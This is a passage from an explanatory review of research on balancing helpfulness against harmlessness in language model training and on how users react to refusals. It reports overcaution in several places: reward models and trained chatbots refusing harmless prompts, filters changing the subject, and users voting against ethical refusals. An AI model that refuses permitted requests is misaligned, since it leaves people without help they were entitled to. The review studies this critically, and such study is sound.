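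The multiplier finds the smallest penalty that meets the limit, but it can't supply an alternative where none exists. The example also shows a weakness of limiting an average, since one user in five still gets called a fool. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also objects that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit.

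Dai and colleagues compared their multiplier with a fixed deduction at seven weights from 0.01 to 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, helpfulness suffered at weights of 5 and above, and harmlessness suffered at weights of 0.5 and below. Weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the multiplier on helpfulness and harmlessness together.

The researchers started with Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, and put it through three rounds of data collection and training. Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. Human raters' judgments also put the final model 364 Elo points above Alpaca-7B in helpfulness and 238 points above it in harmlessness. By the usual Elo formula, which converts rating gaps into win rates, raters would find the final model's response more helpful about 89% of the time and more harmless about 80% of the time.

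Alpaca had no preference training, so this comparison combines the benefit of learning what people find helpful with any preference lost to the harm limit. The limit may therefore have reduced preference even though the result seems to show that it didn't. Comparing against a model trained the same way on helpfulness alone would separate the two effects.

### Safety labels in direct preference optimization

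DPO skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs of responses. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, add safety by editing the pairs before training:

- If the preferred response is safe, keep the pair.
- If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, swap them.
- If both are unsafe, drop the pair.

Training then minimizes

loss = −log σ(β · [g(better) − g(worse)] − Δ)

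where g is the logarithm of how many times more probable a response has become since the start of training. The margin Δ applies only to pairs of one safe and one unsafe response. It forces a wider gap between them, although Kim and colleagues prove that it doesn't change the ideal solution.

Suppose a developer labels A unsafe because of the insult, and B and C safe. The pairs "A over B" and "A over C" are then reversed, while "B over C" stays the same. A model trained on all three responses learns to write B. If the data contains only A and C, the model learns to write C, no matter how strongly people preferred A.

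In effect, λ is infinite for responses labelled unsafe and zero for all others. This protects B, because the small difference in toxicity between B and C no longer matters. But the penalty now depends on the label, so if an annotator marks B as unsafe because it is discouraging, training treats it the same as a threat.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset of about 27,000 training pairs. They also ran XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones (such as how to kill someone in a video game) and 200 harmful prompts. GPT-5.1 judged whether each response was a refusal or harmful.

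| Training | Refusals of harmless prompts | Harmless responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness only | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO without the pairs whose preferred response is unsafe | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

Dropping the bad pairs helped much less than swapping them, so removing examples that favour unsafe responses is apparently not enough, and the model has to be trained against those responses. SafeDPO's strict rule eliminated harmful responses on this test, but the model refused 31 of the 250 harmless prompts, while Safe RLHF refused 8.

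Five people also rated responses to 100 questions from the dataset.

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.430 | 0.868 |
| Safe RLHF | 0.932 | 0.497 |
| SafeDPO | 0.943 | 0.499 |

In Kim and colleagues' study, safety training cut helpfulness by more than 40%, whereas Dai and colleagues' raters saw a large gain. The difference may be partly due to training, since the two Safe RLHF models were trained differently and Dai and colleagues added fresh data in every round. Kim and colleagues also point out that their raters used a different definition of helpfulness from the one behind the dataset. Their automatic scores, based on the dataset's definition or on GPT-4, didn't rank the model without safety training as the most helpful. They suspect that GPT-4 rates responses as more helpful when they are safer.

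So it's risky to rely on an AI judge to tell whether a penalty lowers human preference for a model's answers. The human ratings are limited too, because many of the questions invite a harmful answer. A model that declines to explain how to commit a crime will look unhelpful, even though the developer wanted it to refuse. The ratings can't show how much less helpful the model became on ordinary questions like the one about the lease.

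### One reward model for both aims

A developer can also avoid λ by training a single reward model on a mix of choices about helpfulness and choices about harm. The proportions of the mix then set the balance between the two, as λ otherwise would.

In early work at Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two sets of conversations for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In one, crowdworkers asked for help and chose the better of two responses. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour, including toxic language, and chose the *more* harmful response. Reward models trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. A reward model trained on both could learn to judge both helpfulness and harmlessness, and larger models did this better and were less sensitive to the proportions of the two sets in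 the training data.

Earlier in the project, many of the chatbots gave the same exaggerated answer to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure at all. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A refusal is much easier to learn than a helpful answer, because the model only has to recognize a harmful request and say "I can't answer that".

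The data collection method made this worse. Crowdworkers always picked the more harmful response and the conversation continued from there, so the reward model's training data contained many examples of what not to do but few good replies to harmful requests. A good reply could explain why the request is harmful and try to talk the user out of it. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts, and planned to ask crowdworkers for the best response instead. Safe-completion training, a later method that rewards safe and useful answers over flat refusals, addresses the same gap.

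These results are from 2022, but researchers still use the dataset, which others have since audited for faulty labels. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, used it to train 54 small reward models. They trained each of six models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families on helpfulness, harmlessness or both, with three random seeds. They then measured how often each reward model scored the right response above the wrong one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

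| Test | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions (AlpacaEval, hard) | 95.6% | 15.9% | 94.2% |
| Harmless request, model should answer (XSTest) | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
| Harmful request, model should refuse (XSTest) | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| Wrong answer that looks attractive (LLMBar, manual) | 20.7% | 65.5% | 20.9% |

The harmlessness-only model scored refusals above answers for almost every request in XSTest, and the helpfulness-only model did the opposite. The mixed model did reasonably well on both harmful and harmless requests, but it scored a refusal above a proper answer for 36% of the harmless ones. A chatbot trained on those scores would learn to refuse many requests that people wanted it to answer.

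Tanwar and Atanasova read the last row as a sign that harmlessness training makes a reward model harder to fool. A simpler explanation is that the harmlessness-only model may just give low scores to whatever looks helpful, since it also preferred the worse response on most ordinary instructions. Doing so would raise its accuracy on a test where the attractive answer is always wrong.

Behavioural retention measures the loss as the share of cases the mixed model got right, out of all those that at least one specialized model got right. It averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tests and 0.62 on harmlessness tests. The loss is less severe than these figures suggest, because one specialist nearly always favours answering and the other nearly always favours refusing, so between them they get almost every XSTest case right by default. A single model could keep all of those successes only by judging every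 request perfectly.

More worryingly, the mixed model's scores lay closer to zero even when it ranked the responses correctly. If two responses' scores differ by 0.2 instead of 1.1, the probability the reward model assigns to its choice falls from 75% to 55%, and the chatbot gets a weaker signal about which to write.

The researchers also looked for the conflict inside the models. They selected the 10% of neurons that were most active for each aim and found that about half were shared, compared with the 30% expected by chance. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed model lowered harmlessness scores by 10 percentage points and helpfulness scores by 4.4, while switching off the others lowered scores by about 1 point or less. When they copied the activity of the shared neurons from each specialist into the mixed model, the two copies tended to shift its behaviour in opposite directions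 on harmlessness tests, but there was hardly any pattern on helpfulness tests. The two aims therefore seem to compete for the same parts of a small network, but Bai and colleagues' finding that larger reward models handle the two aims better gives some reason to expect less competition in a large one.

### Who weighs helpfulness against harm?

Developers who use a mixed reward model must still decide whether to ask raters which response is better overall or to ask separately which is more helpful and which is more harmless. Ji and colleagues asked both kinds of question for PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of 166,800 preference records on responses from Llama-family models. It has labels for 19 kinds of harm and three levels of severity. Both people and AI systems annotated the data.

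In one of their examples, a user asks for the most effective poisons. One response begins to explain, and the other says that it can't assist. When quality and safety are judged separately, the first response is better and the second is safer, but when there is only a single question, the second wins. That single answer doesn't show that the refusal gave the user nothing, so a reward model trained on many such answers might learn that people like refusals in general.

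Separate questions also produce more consistent answers. Dai and colleagues found that crowdworkers agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% when they had to weigh the two together. A model trained on the combined judgements became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

That doesn't make the separate questions a better measure of preference. A user who votes for one of two chatbots gives an overall verdict, and disagreement between raters may partly reflect real differences in how much risk or rudeness people will accept for a useful answer. Separate questions don't let raters express those differences. Instead, the developer sets the trade-off by choosing λ or a limit, and the model applies it to every user.

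### Changing the balance after training

If people want different balances, it would help to choose the balance after training instead of fixing it in advance. Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, propose a way to do this by adding and subtracting the parameters of models:

1. Start from one base model and use DPO to train a helpful version.
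2. Swap the better and worse responses in the data, and train an unhelpful version.
3. Subtract the parameters of the unhelpful version from those of the helpful one. The result is a "preference vector" for helpfulness.
4. Do the same with harmlessness.
5. Add both vectors to the base model, each multiplied by a chosen strength η.

new model = base + η₁ · (helpful − unhelpful) + η₂ · (harmless − harmful)

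For example, a parameter might be 0.50 in the base model, 0.58 in the helpful version and 0.46 in the unhelpful one. Its value in the helpfulness vector is then 0.58 − 0.46 = +0.12. If its value in the harmlessness vector is −0.08, adding both to the base model at full strength gives 0.54, and halving the harmlessness strength gives 0.58. Doing this for billions of parameters takes seconds and needs no further training.

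Liang and colleagues compared this with Safe RLHF, Reward Soup and BFPO. Reward Soup trains one model for each aim and averages the models' parameters, while BFPO uses a single ranking that covers both aims in a DPO-style loss. Human participants ranked the four methods' responses to sets of questions, and a response's win rate is the share of the other responses that ranked below it. The refusals are responses to TruthfulQA, a set of harmless factual questions, and the toxicity scores come from Perspective for 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

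| Method | Win rate, helpfulness | Win rate, harmlessness | Refusals of harmless questions | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soup | 38.4% | 58.6% | 18.9% | 0.066 |
| Safe RLHF | 31.8% | 55.0% | 21.2% | 0.069 |
| BFPO | 52.3% | 34.1% | 6.5% | 0.051 |
| Preference vectors | 77.5% | 52.2% | 10.1% | 0.047 |

People found the preference-vector responses by far the most helpful and only slightly less harmless than those of the two methods they judged most harmless. Toxicity scores are low for all the methods, but those two have the highest, and BFPO, which people judged least harmless, has one of the lowest. A developer would learn almost nothing from these Perspective scores about which model gives dangerous advice.

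The evaluation was small, with ten sets of ten questions. The training method seems to matter as much as the vectors. Building the vectors with reinforcement learning instead of DPO raised the same Llama model's refusal rate on harmless questions from 10.1% to 69.8%. Some conflict between aims also remained. On a smaller Llama model, adding vectors for psychological support and honesty lowered the helpfulness score from 1.39 to 1.01.

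The method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also postpones the choice. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text.

An adjustable balance could give both the café owner who wants a blunt verdict and the one who wants a gentle verdict a version that suits them. This is reasonable for rudeness, which mostly affects the person who asked for it. But the harmlessness vector in these experiments covers dangerous advice as well as insults, and setting η below zero deliberately makes the model more harmful. A developer who wants to let users choose the tone would first need a separate vector for toxic wording, trained on pairs like A and B that differ only in the insult.

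## Do people prefer the less toxic response in direct comparisons?

To test whether people prefer less toxic responses, researchers would ideally show them pairs that differ only in the insult, such as "Only a fool would sign this lease" and "Don't sign this lease", each followed by the same reason. But detoxification methods usually also change the topic, grammar or length, so a person who rejects the less toxic response may be objecting to one of those changes.

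The result also depends on what the researchers ask. Suppose people see both sentences about the lease, along with the evasive reply that every lease has pros and cons.

- **Which response is the least toxic?** Probably the evasive one, since it criticizes nobody.
- **Which is the best detoxified version of the insult?** "Don't sign this lease", since it keeps the point about the rent.
- **Which would you rather receive?** Many people would choose "Don't sign this lease" again, but someone who enjoys blunt advice might choose the insult.

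Only the last question measures preference, and researchers have often asked one of the others.

### Which chatbot would people rather use?

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) asked a similar question in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*. They added filters to Meta's BlenderBot, which was trained mostly on Reddit. A classifier checked each user message and each chatbot reply. If it flagged either, the system changed the subject, for example by proposing to talk about the musician Gary Numan. The researchers also trained some versions of the chatbot to change the subject without a separate classifier.

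The researchers tested safety on 180 conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to goad a chatbot into saying something offensive. Three people judged whether each version's next reply was acceptable. To test preference, they showed crowdworkers two ordinary conversations, one with the filtered chatbot and one with the unfiltered one, and asked, "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?"

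| Version of BlenderBot | Acceptable replies to provocation | Win rate against the unfiltered version | Changes of subject in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 55.0% | – | – |
| Safety classifier | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| Safety classifier trained on provocation | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |
| Sensitive-topic classifier | 73.3% | 37% | 8.0% |
| Safety and sensitive-topic classifiers | 92.2% | 50% | 8.0% |
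| Trained to change the subject | 75.6% | 46% | 0.0% |

Only the 37% differs significantly from an even split. The last column shows that in the ordinary conversations the crowdworkers compared, the classifier trained on provocation made the chatbot change the subject only about once in 330 replies, so the two chatbots were nearly identical. Xu and colleagues conclude that a chatbot can be both safe and engaging, but these results seem to support a narrower conclusion.

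The filter made a real difference in replies to provocation, but the researchers didn't ask anyone which of those replies they would rather receive. When a user said that old people were gross, the unfiltered chatbot agreed, while the filtered one brought up Gary Numan. The researchers count the second reply as a success. The experiment shows that a filter does little harm if it rarely interrupts innocent conversations, but it doesn't show whether people like what the filter does when it interrupts.

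The sensitive-topic classifier, which steered away from subjects such as politics, religion and medical advice, interrupted more often and lost 37 to 63. Frequent interruptions don't seem to fully explain the loss, because the combination of both classifiers interrupted just as often and tied with the unfiltered chatbot. Xu and colleagues say they aren't sure why.

Another version learned to give a canned apology ("I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say") instead of changing the subject, and it lost 40 to 60. The researchers suggest that a new topic is more engaging than a bland apology. However, the version trained to change the subject almost never did so in the conversations people compared, so new topics can't explain its better result.

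### Better at following instructions, including rude ones

Training on preferences produced a much larger gain. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors provided the training data and most of the evaluations. On prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI, they preferred InstructGPT's response to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions.

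InstructGPT also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when both were instructed to be respectful. But the average Perspective scores on 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts suggest that lower toxicity was not the reason people preferred InstructGPT. All the models in the table have 175 billion parameters, and the "imitation only" model has had only the first step of RLHF.

| Instruction before the prompt | GPT-3 | Imitation only | InstructGPT |
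|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction about tone, InstructGPT is no less toxic than GPT-3. An instruction to be respectful lowers InstructGPT's toxicity score but barely changes GPT-3's, and an instruction to be offensive raises InstructGPT's score far more than GPT-3's. The contractors also rated InstructGPT less toxic than GPT-3 with the respectful instruction, but not without it. InstructGPT had apparently become better at following instructions, including those about tone.

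This improvement could produce both results even if people didn't care about toxicity. On the customers' prompts, InstructGPT more often attempted the right task and kept to explicit limits such as a maximum length, and it made up fewer facts. The contractors also found it more appropriate for a customer assistant, which may partly reflect politeness. But responses that were violent or sexual, or that denigrated a protected group, were too rare on these prompts to show a significant difference between the models, so lower toxicity can't explain much of the 85%.

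The contractors' choices also differ from those of ordinary users. OpenAI selected the contractors partly for their ability to spot harmful content, but this probably didn't matter much, because a separate group of contractors who had not taken the selection test had similar preferences. OpenAI also asked the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, and they were judging answers to other people's requests.

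### Less toxic text can be worse text

In the same project, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rate continuations of RealToxicityPrompts for toxicity, for how well they continued the prompt and for overall preference. The imitation-only model was rated the least toxic, but it also continued the prompts worst and ranked last in preference. The researchers suspect that it wrote very short or degenerate responses. Short responses have less room for toxic content, so the low toxicity score may simply mean that the model wrote very little.

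Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, a different team from the one that filtered BlenderBot, measured the loss of quality in more detail. They compared GPT-2 with four detoxified versions:

- In the first, GPT-2 trains further on non-toxic comments.
- In PPLM, a toxicity classifier adjusts GPT-2's internal activity while it writes.
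- In GeDi, a smaller model changes the probabilities of GPT-2's next words.
- With output filtering, GPT-2 writes ten continuations and the system keeps the one that a classifier finds least toxic.

The prompts were the first halves of 100 tweets, 50 in African American English and 50 in what the researchers call White-Aligned English. Each model added 30 tokens. Three crowdworkers judged each pair of continuations, one from the original GPT-2 and one from a detoxified version. They decided which was less toxic, was more fluent, stayed closer to the topic and better matched the prompt's style.

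Raters found all four detoxified versions less toxic than the original. But more than 80% of them found GeDi's continuations less on topic, and they rated every version less fluent except the one with further training.

The losses were larger for African American English on every measure of quality, and largest for topic. GeDi won the topic comparison half as often on these prompts as on White-Aligned ones. One prompt was about confronting a man who had been disrespecting a woman. GeDi continued it with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors", and the version with further training continued it with "in a dress because I'm in my 60s".

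Xu and colleagues trace this to the toxicity labels that detoxification methods rely on. Crowdworkers who don't know African American English often mislabel it as toxic, so the methods suppress the dialect along with the abuse.

Stronger detoxification widened the gap in perplexity between African American English and White-Aligned English. Perplexity can be thought of as the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-Aligned English. With the strongest setting of GeDi, it was almost 400 times as high. Part of the loss in quality may have occurred because the methods learned from online comments but were tested on tweets. Crowdworkers unfamiliar with African American English may also have underrated the fluency of continuations in it.

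Even so, the experiment doesn't measure preference, because none of the four questions asks which continuation is better overall. In one example from the crowdworkers' instructions, the continuation marked as less toxic is also described as nonsensical, with digressions about a puppy and the film *Avatar*, while the other is more fluent and closer to the topic. Most users would presumably reject nonsense whatever its toxicity, but it is unknown how much fluency they would give up to avoid an insult.

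### Rewriting a word or the whole sentence

Newer models can rewrite a rude sentence instead of continuing it, which raises the question of how much to change. In *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, Park (2026) compared two prompts for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The free prompt asked for a respectful and appropriate version of the whole sentence. The span-guided prompt listed the harmful words and asked the model to rewrite only those.

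Park tested both on 60 English sentences. Half were manually curated, and half came from HateXplain, a collection of posts in which people had marked the offensive words. All 31 annotators judged all 60 pairs of rewrites without knowing which prompt had produced each one. The question was "Which output is more appropriate as a detoxified version of the input?" A rewrite won if more annotators chose it than chose the other rewrite or "no clear difference".

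| Sentences | Free rewrite won | Span-guided rewrite won | No winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 strongly harmful | 13 | 14 | 3 |
| 30 mildly harmful | 26 | 1 | 3 |
| All 60 | 39 | 15 | 6 |

The annotators did not always prefer the same method. For "You're a fucking waste of space", the span-guided rewrite removed only the swear word, leaving "You're a waste of space". The annotators preferred the free rewrite, "You don't seem to be contributing much right now", by 25 votes to 4. When the original called someone a liar and a fraud, the free rewrite replaced the accusation with an offer to clear up a possible misunderstanding. The annotators preferred the span-guided version, which kept the accusation of dishonesty, by 23 votes to 8.

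Changing a single word can also reverse a criticism. One rewrite changed "That was a dumb comment" to "That was a thoughtful comment" but kept the original advice to think before speaking.

The annotators' reasons fit these examples. When they chose a free rewrite, their main reason in 65% of cases was that it removed more toxicity or that the other rewrite left too much. When they chose a span-guided rewrite, their main reason in 69% of cases was that it preserved the meaning or avoided needless changes.

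The result may depend on the wording of the prompts. Only the free prompt asked for an "appropriate" sentence, and the annotators were then asked which rewrite was more "appropriate". Park also warns that the division into strong and mild sentences is rough and unvalidated. More importantly, both options were detoxified, so the annotators could not choose the original. They were judging edits to somebody else's insult, and people doing that may want a milder sentence than a user who has asked for a frank opinion.

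### Why automatic wins are not votes

Park also reports wins decided by a formula, without human votes. The formula is much like the one Shao and colleagues used to choose between rewrites. It scores each rewrite by its reduction in toxicity, weighted by λ, plus its similarity to the original, weighted by 1 − λ. Perspective measures toxicity, and another model measures similarity. For the 30 HateXplain sentences, the span-guided rewrites reduced toxicity by 0.424 on average and had an average similarity of 0.911, compared with 0.527 and 0.862 for the free rewrites. With λ = 0.6, these averages give scores of 0.619 for span-guided rewriting and 0.661 for free rewriting.

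Which rewrite wins depends largely on λ. The span-guided rewrite wins 26 of the 30 sentences if only similarity counts (λ = 0), and 7 if only toxicity counts (λ = 1). With λ = 0.6, the free rewrite wins 70% of the sentences. This is close to its 65% in the human vote, but that vote covered 30 more sentences, and a λ of 0.2 would have given the free rewrite only 30%.

Park repeated the automatic comparison with five models on 300 HateXplain sentences, and the free rewrites won between 63% and 79% of the time. The formula therefore behaves consistently across models, but these results add no evidence about what people prefer. The formula also handles reversals of meaning poorly. "That was a thoughtful comment" would probably score well because it shares most of its words with the original and contains no insult.

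GPT-4o predicted the annotators' preferences poorly. Given the same 60 pairs, it chose the free rewrite 42 times and the span-guided one 5 times, with 13 ties. Where both GPT-4o and the annotators had a clear choice, they agreed on 67% of the sentences. A judge that always chose the free rewrite would have agreed with the annotators on 72% of the sentences where they had a clear choice. GPT-4o also did not reproduce the annotators' very different verdicts on strong and mild sentences.

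### Rude answers and their replacements

*Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (Candello, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) examines a small language model that rewrites another model's answers to remove harm. The participants, 57 employees of one multinational company, could choose the original answer over the rewrite. Most of the original answers contained insults, sarcasm or prejudice.

Participants first rated rewritten answers without seeing the originals. They then compared 12 pairs of original and rewritten answers, three for each of four criteria, making 684 choices in total. Overall, they chose the rewritten answer 66.8% of the time.

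| Criterion | Meaning | Chose the rewritten answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Free from prejudice and favouritism | 88% |
| Competence | Removes the harm in the original | 66% |
| Relevance | Helps the user complete a task or decide | 63% |
| Faithfulness | Keeps the original's meaning | 51% |

The results behind these averages varied widely by question. People chose the rewritten answer as more competent 98% of the time on one question, 90% on another and 9% on a third. The 98% was for a question about having different moral values from one's parents. The original answer told the user to let the parents know how wrong they were, while the rewritten answer recommended talking.

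The 9% was for a question about national flags. The original answer politely declined and contained no insult, while the rewritten answer was about employees covering for each other at lunchtime. With so few questions, one absurd rewrite can change the average a lot.

Many of the other rewrites were also poor. When a user asked for the cheapest place to buy a paperback, the original answer called the user selfish but did suggest a garage sale. The rewrite praised paper books in broken English and named no shop, and participants chose it 37% of the time. Participants said errors in grammar and punctuation made them trust an answer less. They might therefore have chosen the rewrites more often if a better model had written them, though less insulting originals would have been harder to beat.

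In interviews, participants put relevance first. One said that fairness doesn't help if an answer isn't relevant. Participants preferred an imperfect original that engaged with the question to a rewrite that avoided it. Several wanted the model to change only the harmful part.

Participants also gave the rewritten answers lower ratings once they saw them next to the originals. Candello and colleagues think the comparison made people more critical. But everyone had first rated the rewritten answers alone, so the drop could also come from seeing them a second time. If the comparison was the cause, ratings of a filtered response alone will overestimate how highly people would rate it beside the original. Users of a filtered chatbot normally see only the filtered response, so they can't make that comparison.

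The study only partly shows which response people would rather receive, because participants chose by a particular criterion. Relevance is the criterion closest to that preference, and participants judging relevance chose the rewritten answers 63% of the time. They had also already rated half of the rewritten answers, so they presumably knew which ones the system had cleaned up.

### What changed besides the toxicity

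| Study | What people judged | Does it show which response they would rather receive? | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues (2020) | Which chatbot they would rather talk to | Yes, but the filter rarely acted | Topic |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Overall preference, and toxicity separately | Mostly, though for other people's requests | Instruction-following, accuracy, possibly length |
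| Xu and colleagues (2021) | Toxicity, fluency, topic and style | No | Fluency, topic, style |
| Park | The better detoxified version | No | Amount of meaning kept |
| Candello and colleagues | A choice under one of four criteria | Partly | Grammar, topic |

People most clearly preferred the less toxic response when the original was hostile or prejudiced and the replacement still addressed the question. They preferred the original when the replacement no longer answered the question, and probably also when the replacement was very short. When a filter rarely intervened, they had no clear preference. None of these experiments isolates the effect of toxicity itself, so a developer can't use them to predict how many users would choose a civil answer over an equally good rude one.

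The two recent studies seem to differ on how much people want rewritten. Candello and colleagues' participants wanted to change only the harmful part, while Park's annotators usually preferred a new sentence. This may be because the texts differ. Most of Park's examples are entirely insulting, so removing a word leaves either a milder insult or a sentence that makes no sense. A chatbot's answer is longer, and the insult is often separate from the useful part.

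One of Candello and colleagues' questions was whether society should decide whom you marry. The original answer was that the choice is yours alone, followed by "I'm sure you'd make a terrible partner anyway." The rewriting model replaced the whole answer with one that began with a garbled sentence about societal norms and worse partners. If it had deleted only the last sentence, participants would have compared two answers that differed only in the insult.

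## How much do users dislike a refusal?

A refusal gets a low toxicity score but does not give users what they asked for. Two large studies measure how users react. One counts votes for and against refusals, and the other records whether users continue the conversation after a refusal.

### Refusals in Chatbot Arena

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 votes from Chatbot Arena, the website where visitors compare two anonymous models. He used only conversations with a single prompt, so each vote concerns one pair of responses. To find the refusals among almost 100,000 responses, he took four steps:

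1. Search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "as an AI model". This turned up about 6,700 pairs.
2. Label both responses in 1,750 of those pairs by hand.
3. Train a classifier on the labels.
4. Run the classifier on every response.

The labels record the reason for a model's reservation and whether it still attempts the task. In an ethical refusal, the model declines on grounds of harm, law or morality, and in a technical refusal, it declines because it lacks the data or the ability. In a disclaimer, the model expresses the same kind of reservation but then attempts the task. For example, one model said that it didn't encourage gambling and then gave the betting formula the user wanted. A response that declines the request but offers help with something else still counts as a refusal.

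| Type of response | Share of all responses | Won | Lost | Tied | Won, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | 52% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 53% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 43% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 26% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 14% |

The last column divides wins by wins plus losses, so an ethical refusal gets 8 / (8 + 51), or about 14%. There were many ties, probably because the other model often refused too and voters had little reason to prefer one refusal to another. When the other model gave an ordinary answer, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time and technical refusals 13%. The win rate for ethical disclaimers is also inflated because some of them were compared with refusals. Against ordinary answers, they won 27% of the time.

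Pasch also adjusted for the two models, the other response, and each response's length and similarity to the prompt. After this adjustment, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal lowered it by 21. The raw gap between ordinary answers and ethical refusals was smaller, at 28 points, presumably because refusals had weaker opponents, which the adjustment takes into account.

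Pasch suggests that users mind ethical refusals more because they imply a judgement about the user, while a technical refusal only admits a limitation. The votes can't confirm this, since voters gave no reasons. Another possible explanation is that the other model's answer tends to be better when the refusal is ethical. If one model says it can't look up today's gold price, the other probably can't either, and its answer may be a guess. But if one model declines to write a rude joke, the other may have written the joke the user wanted.

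The classifier was right on about 88% of held-out responses, and its labels came from one person. Random mistakes of this kind would usually make the categories look more alike, so they are unlikely to have created such a large gap. The selection of voters matters more, because Arena visitors choose to test chatbots and some may deliberately test the limits. The result also holds only for human voters. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025), AI judges rated the same ethical refusals much more favorably.

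### When the penalty is smaller

Pasch ran OpenAI's moderation classifier on each prompt that had received an ethical refusal, and it flagged only 30% of them. The rest included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games.

| Prompt | Ethical refusals | Won | Lost | Tied | Won, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 796 | 11% | 43% | 45% | 20% |
| Not flagged | 1,859 | 7% | 55% | 38% | 11% |

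Pasch's explanation is that people accept a refusal more readily when they can see a good reason for it. Someone who asks how to hide a café's cash sales from the tax office may half expect the chatbot to decline, but a user who asks for a joke about landlords doesn't expect it to, and may feel accused of wrongdoing if it does.

This is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if users had no such sense of fairness. Two models are more likely to both refuse a flagrant request than a mild one, so refusals of flagged prompts would more often be compared with another refusal. Ties did rise from 38% to 45%, and this comparison doesn't adjust for the opponent. Voters still rejected refusals of flagged prompts about four times as often as they chose them.

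The results for separate kinds of harm are less reliable. Refusals won 15% to 17% of the time when the prompt involved hate or illegal activity, but only 5% when it was sexual or violent. There were only 41 hateful prompts and 42 sexual ones. The published percentages for sexual and violent prompts are also identical in every column, which may be a copying error, since one group is more than five times as large as the other.

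Detailed refusals did better too. An ethical refusal one standard deviation longer than another won 9 percentage points more often, a large gain given the average win rate of 8%. One that was a standard deviation closer in meaning to the prompt won 1.6 points more often. An apology like "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" is short and only loosely related to the prompt. A longer refusal has room for a reason or an alternative, which Pasch thinks users read as signs of effort.

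However, extra length raised the win rate of responses in general by about 8 points. Longer refusals may therefore do better mostly because of a general preference for longer responses, and padding might help as much as an explanation. Length made no clear difference to technical refusals. Experiments that vary the wording directly are better evidence. In one, *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), partial compliance drew the least negative reactions.

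### The same prompt, refused and answered

Arena voters see a refusal next to another response, often the answer that the first model withheld, but most users see only the refusal. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured how often a refusal makes users end the conversation. He used 354,127 logged conversations from a public demonstration site where people could pick from a list of models and from a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models. An AI judge marked whether the first response was a refusal, and a user counted as continuing if they sent a second message.

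Comparing all refused conversations with all answered ones would be misleading. Suppose that half of users return after a mild prompt but only 20% return after a provocative one, whatever the response. A model receives 1,000 prompts of each kind and refuses 10% of the mild ones and 70% of the provocative ones. Of the 800 users who were refused, 190 return (24%). Of the 1,200 who got an answer, 510 return (43%). Refusals appear to lower the return rate by 19 points, although they had no effect.

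One way around this problem is to use the random variation in a chatbot's responses, since the same model can refuse a prompt once and answer it another time. When users send identical prompts, chance largely decides who gets the refusal, much as in a randomized experiment.

In one matched pair, two conversations with Vicuna-13b, an open chatbot from 2023, began with the same request for a slightly violent speech by a gangster. The model refused one user, who left, and complied with the other, who continued. If continuing counts as 1 and leaving as 0, the difference for this pair is 0 − 1 = −1. The difference is 0 for a pair in which both users leave. The average difference over all pairs estimates the effect of a refusal on whether users continue.

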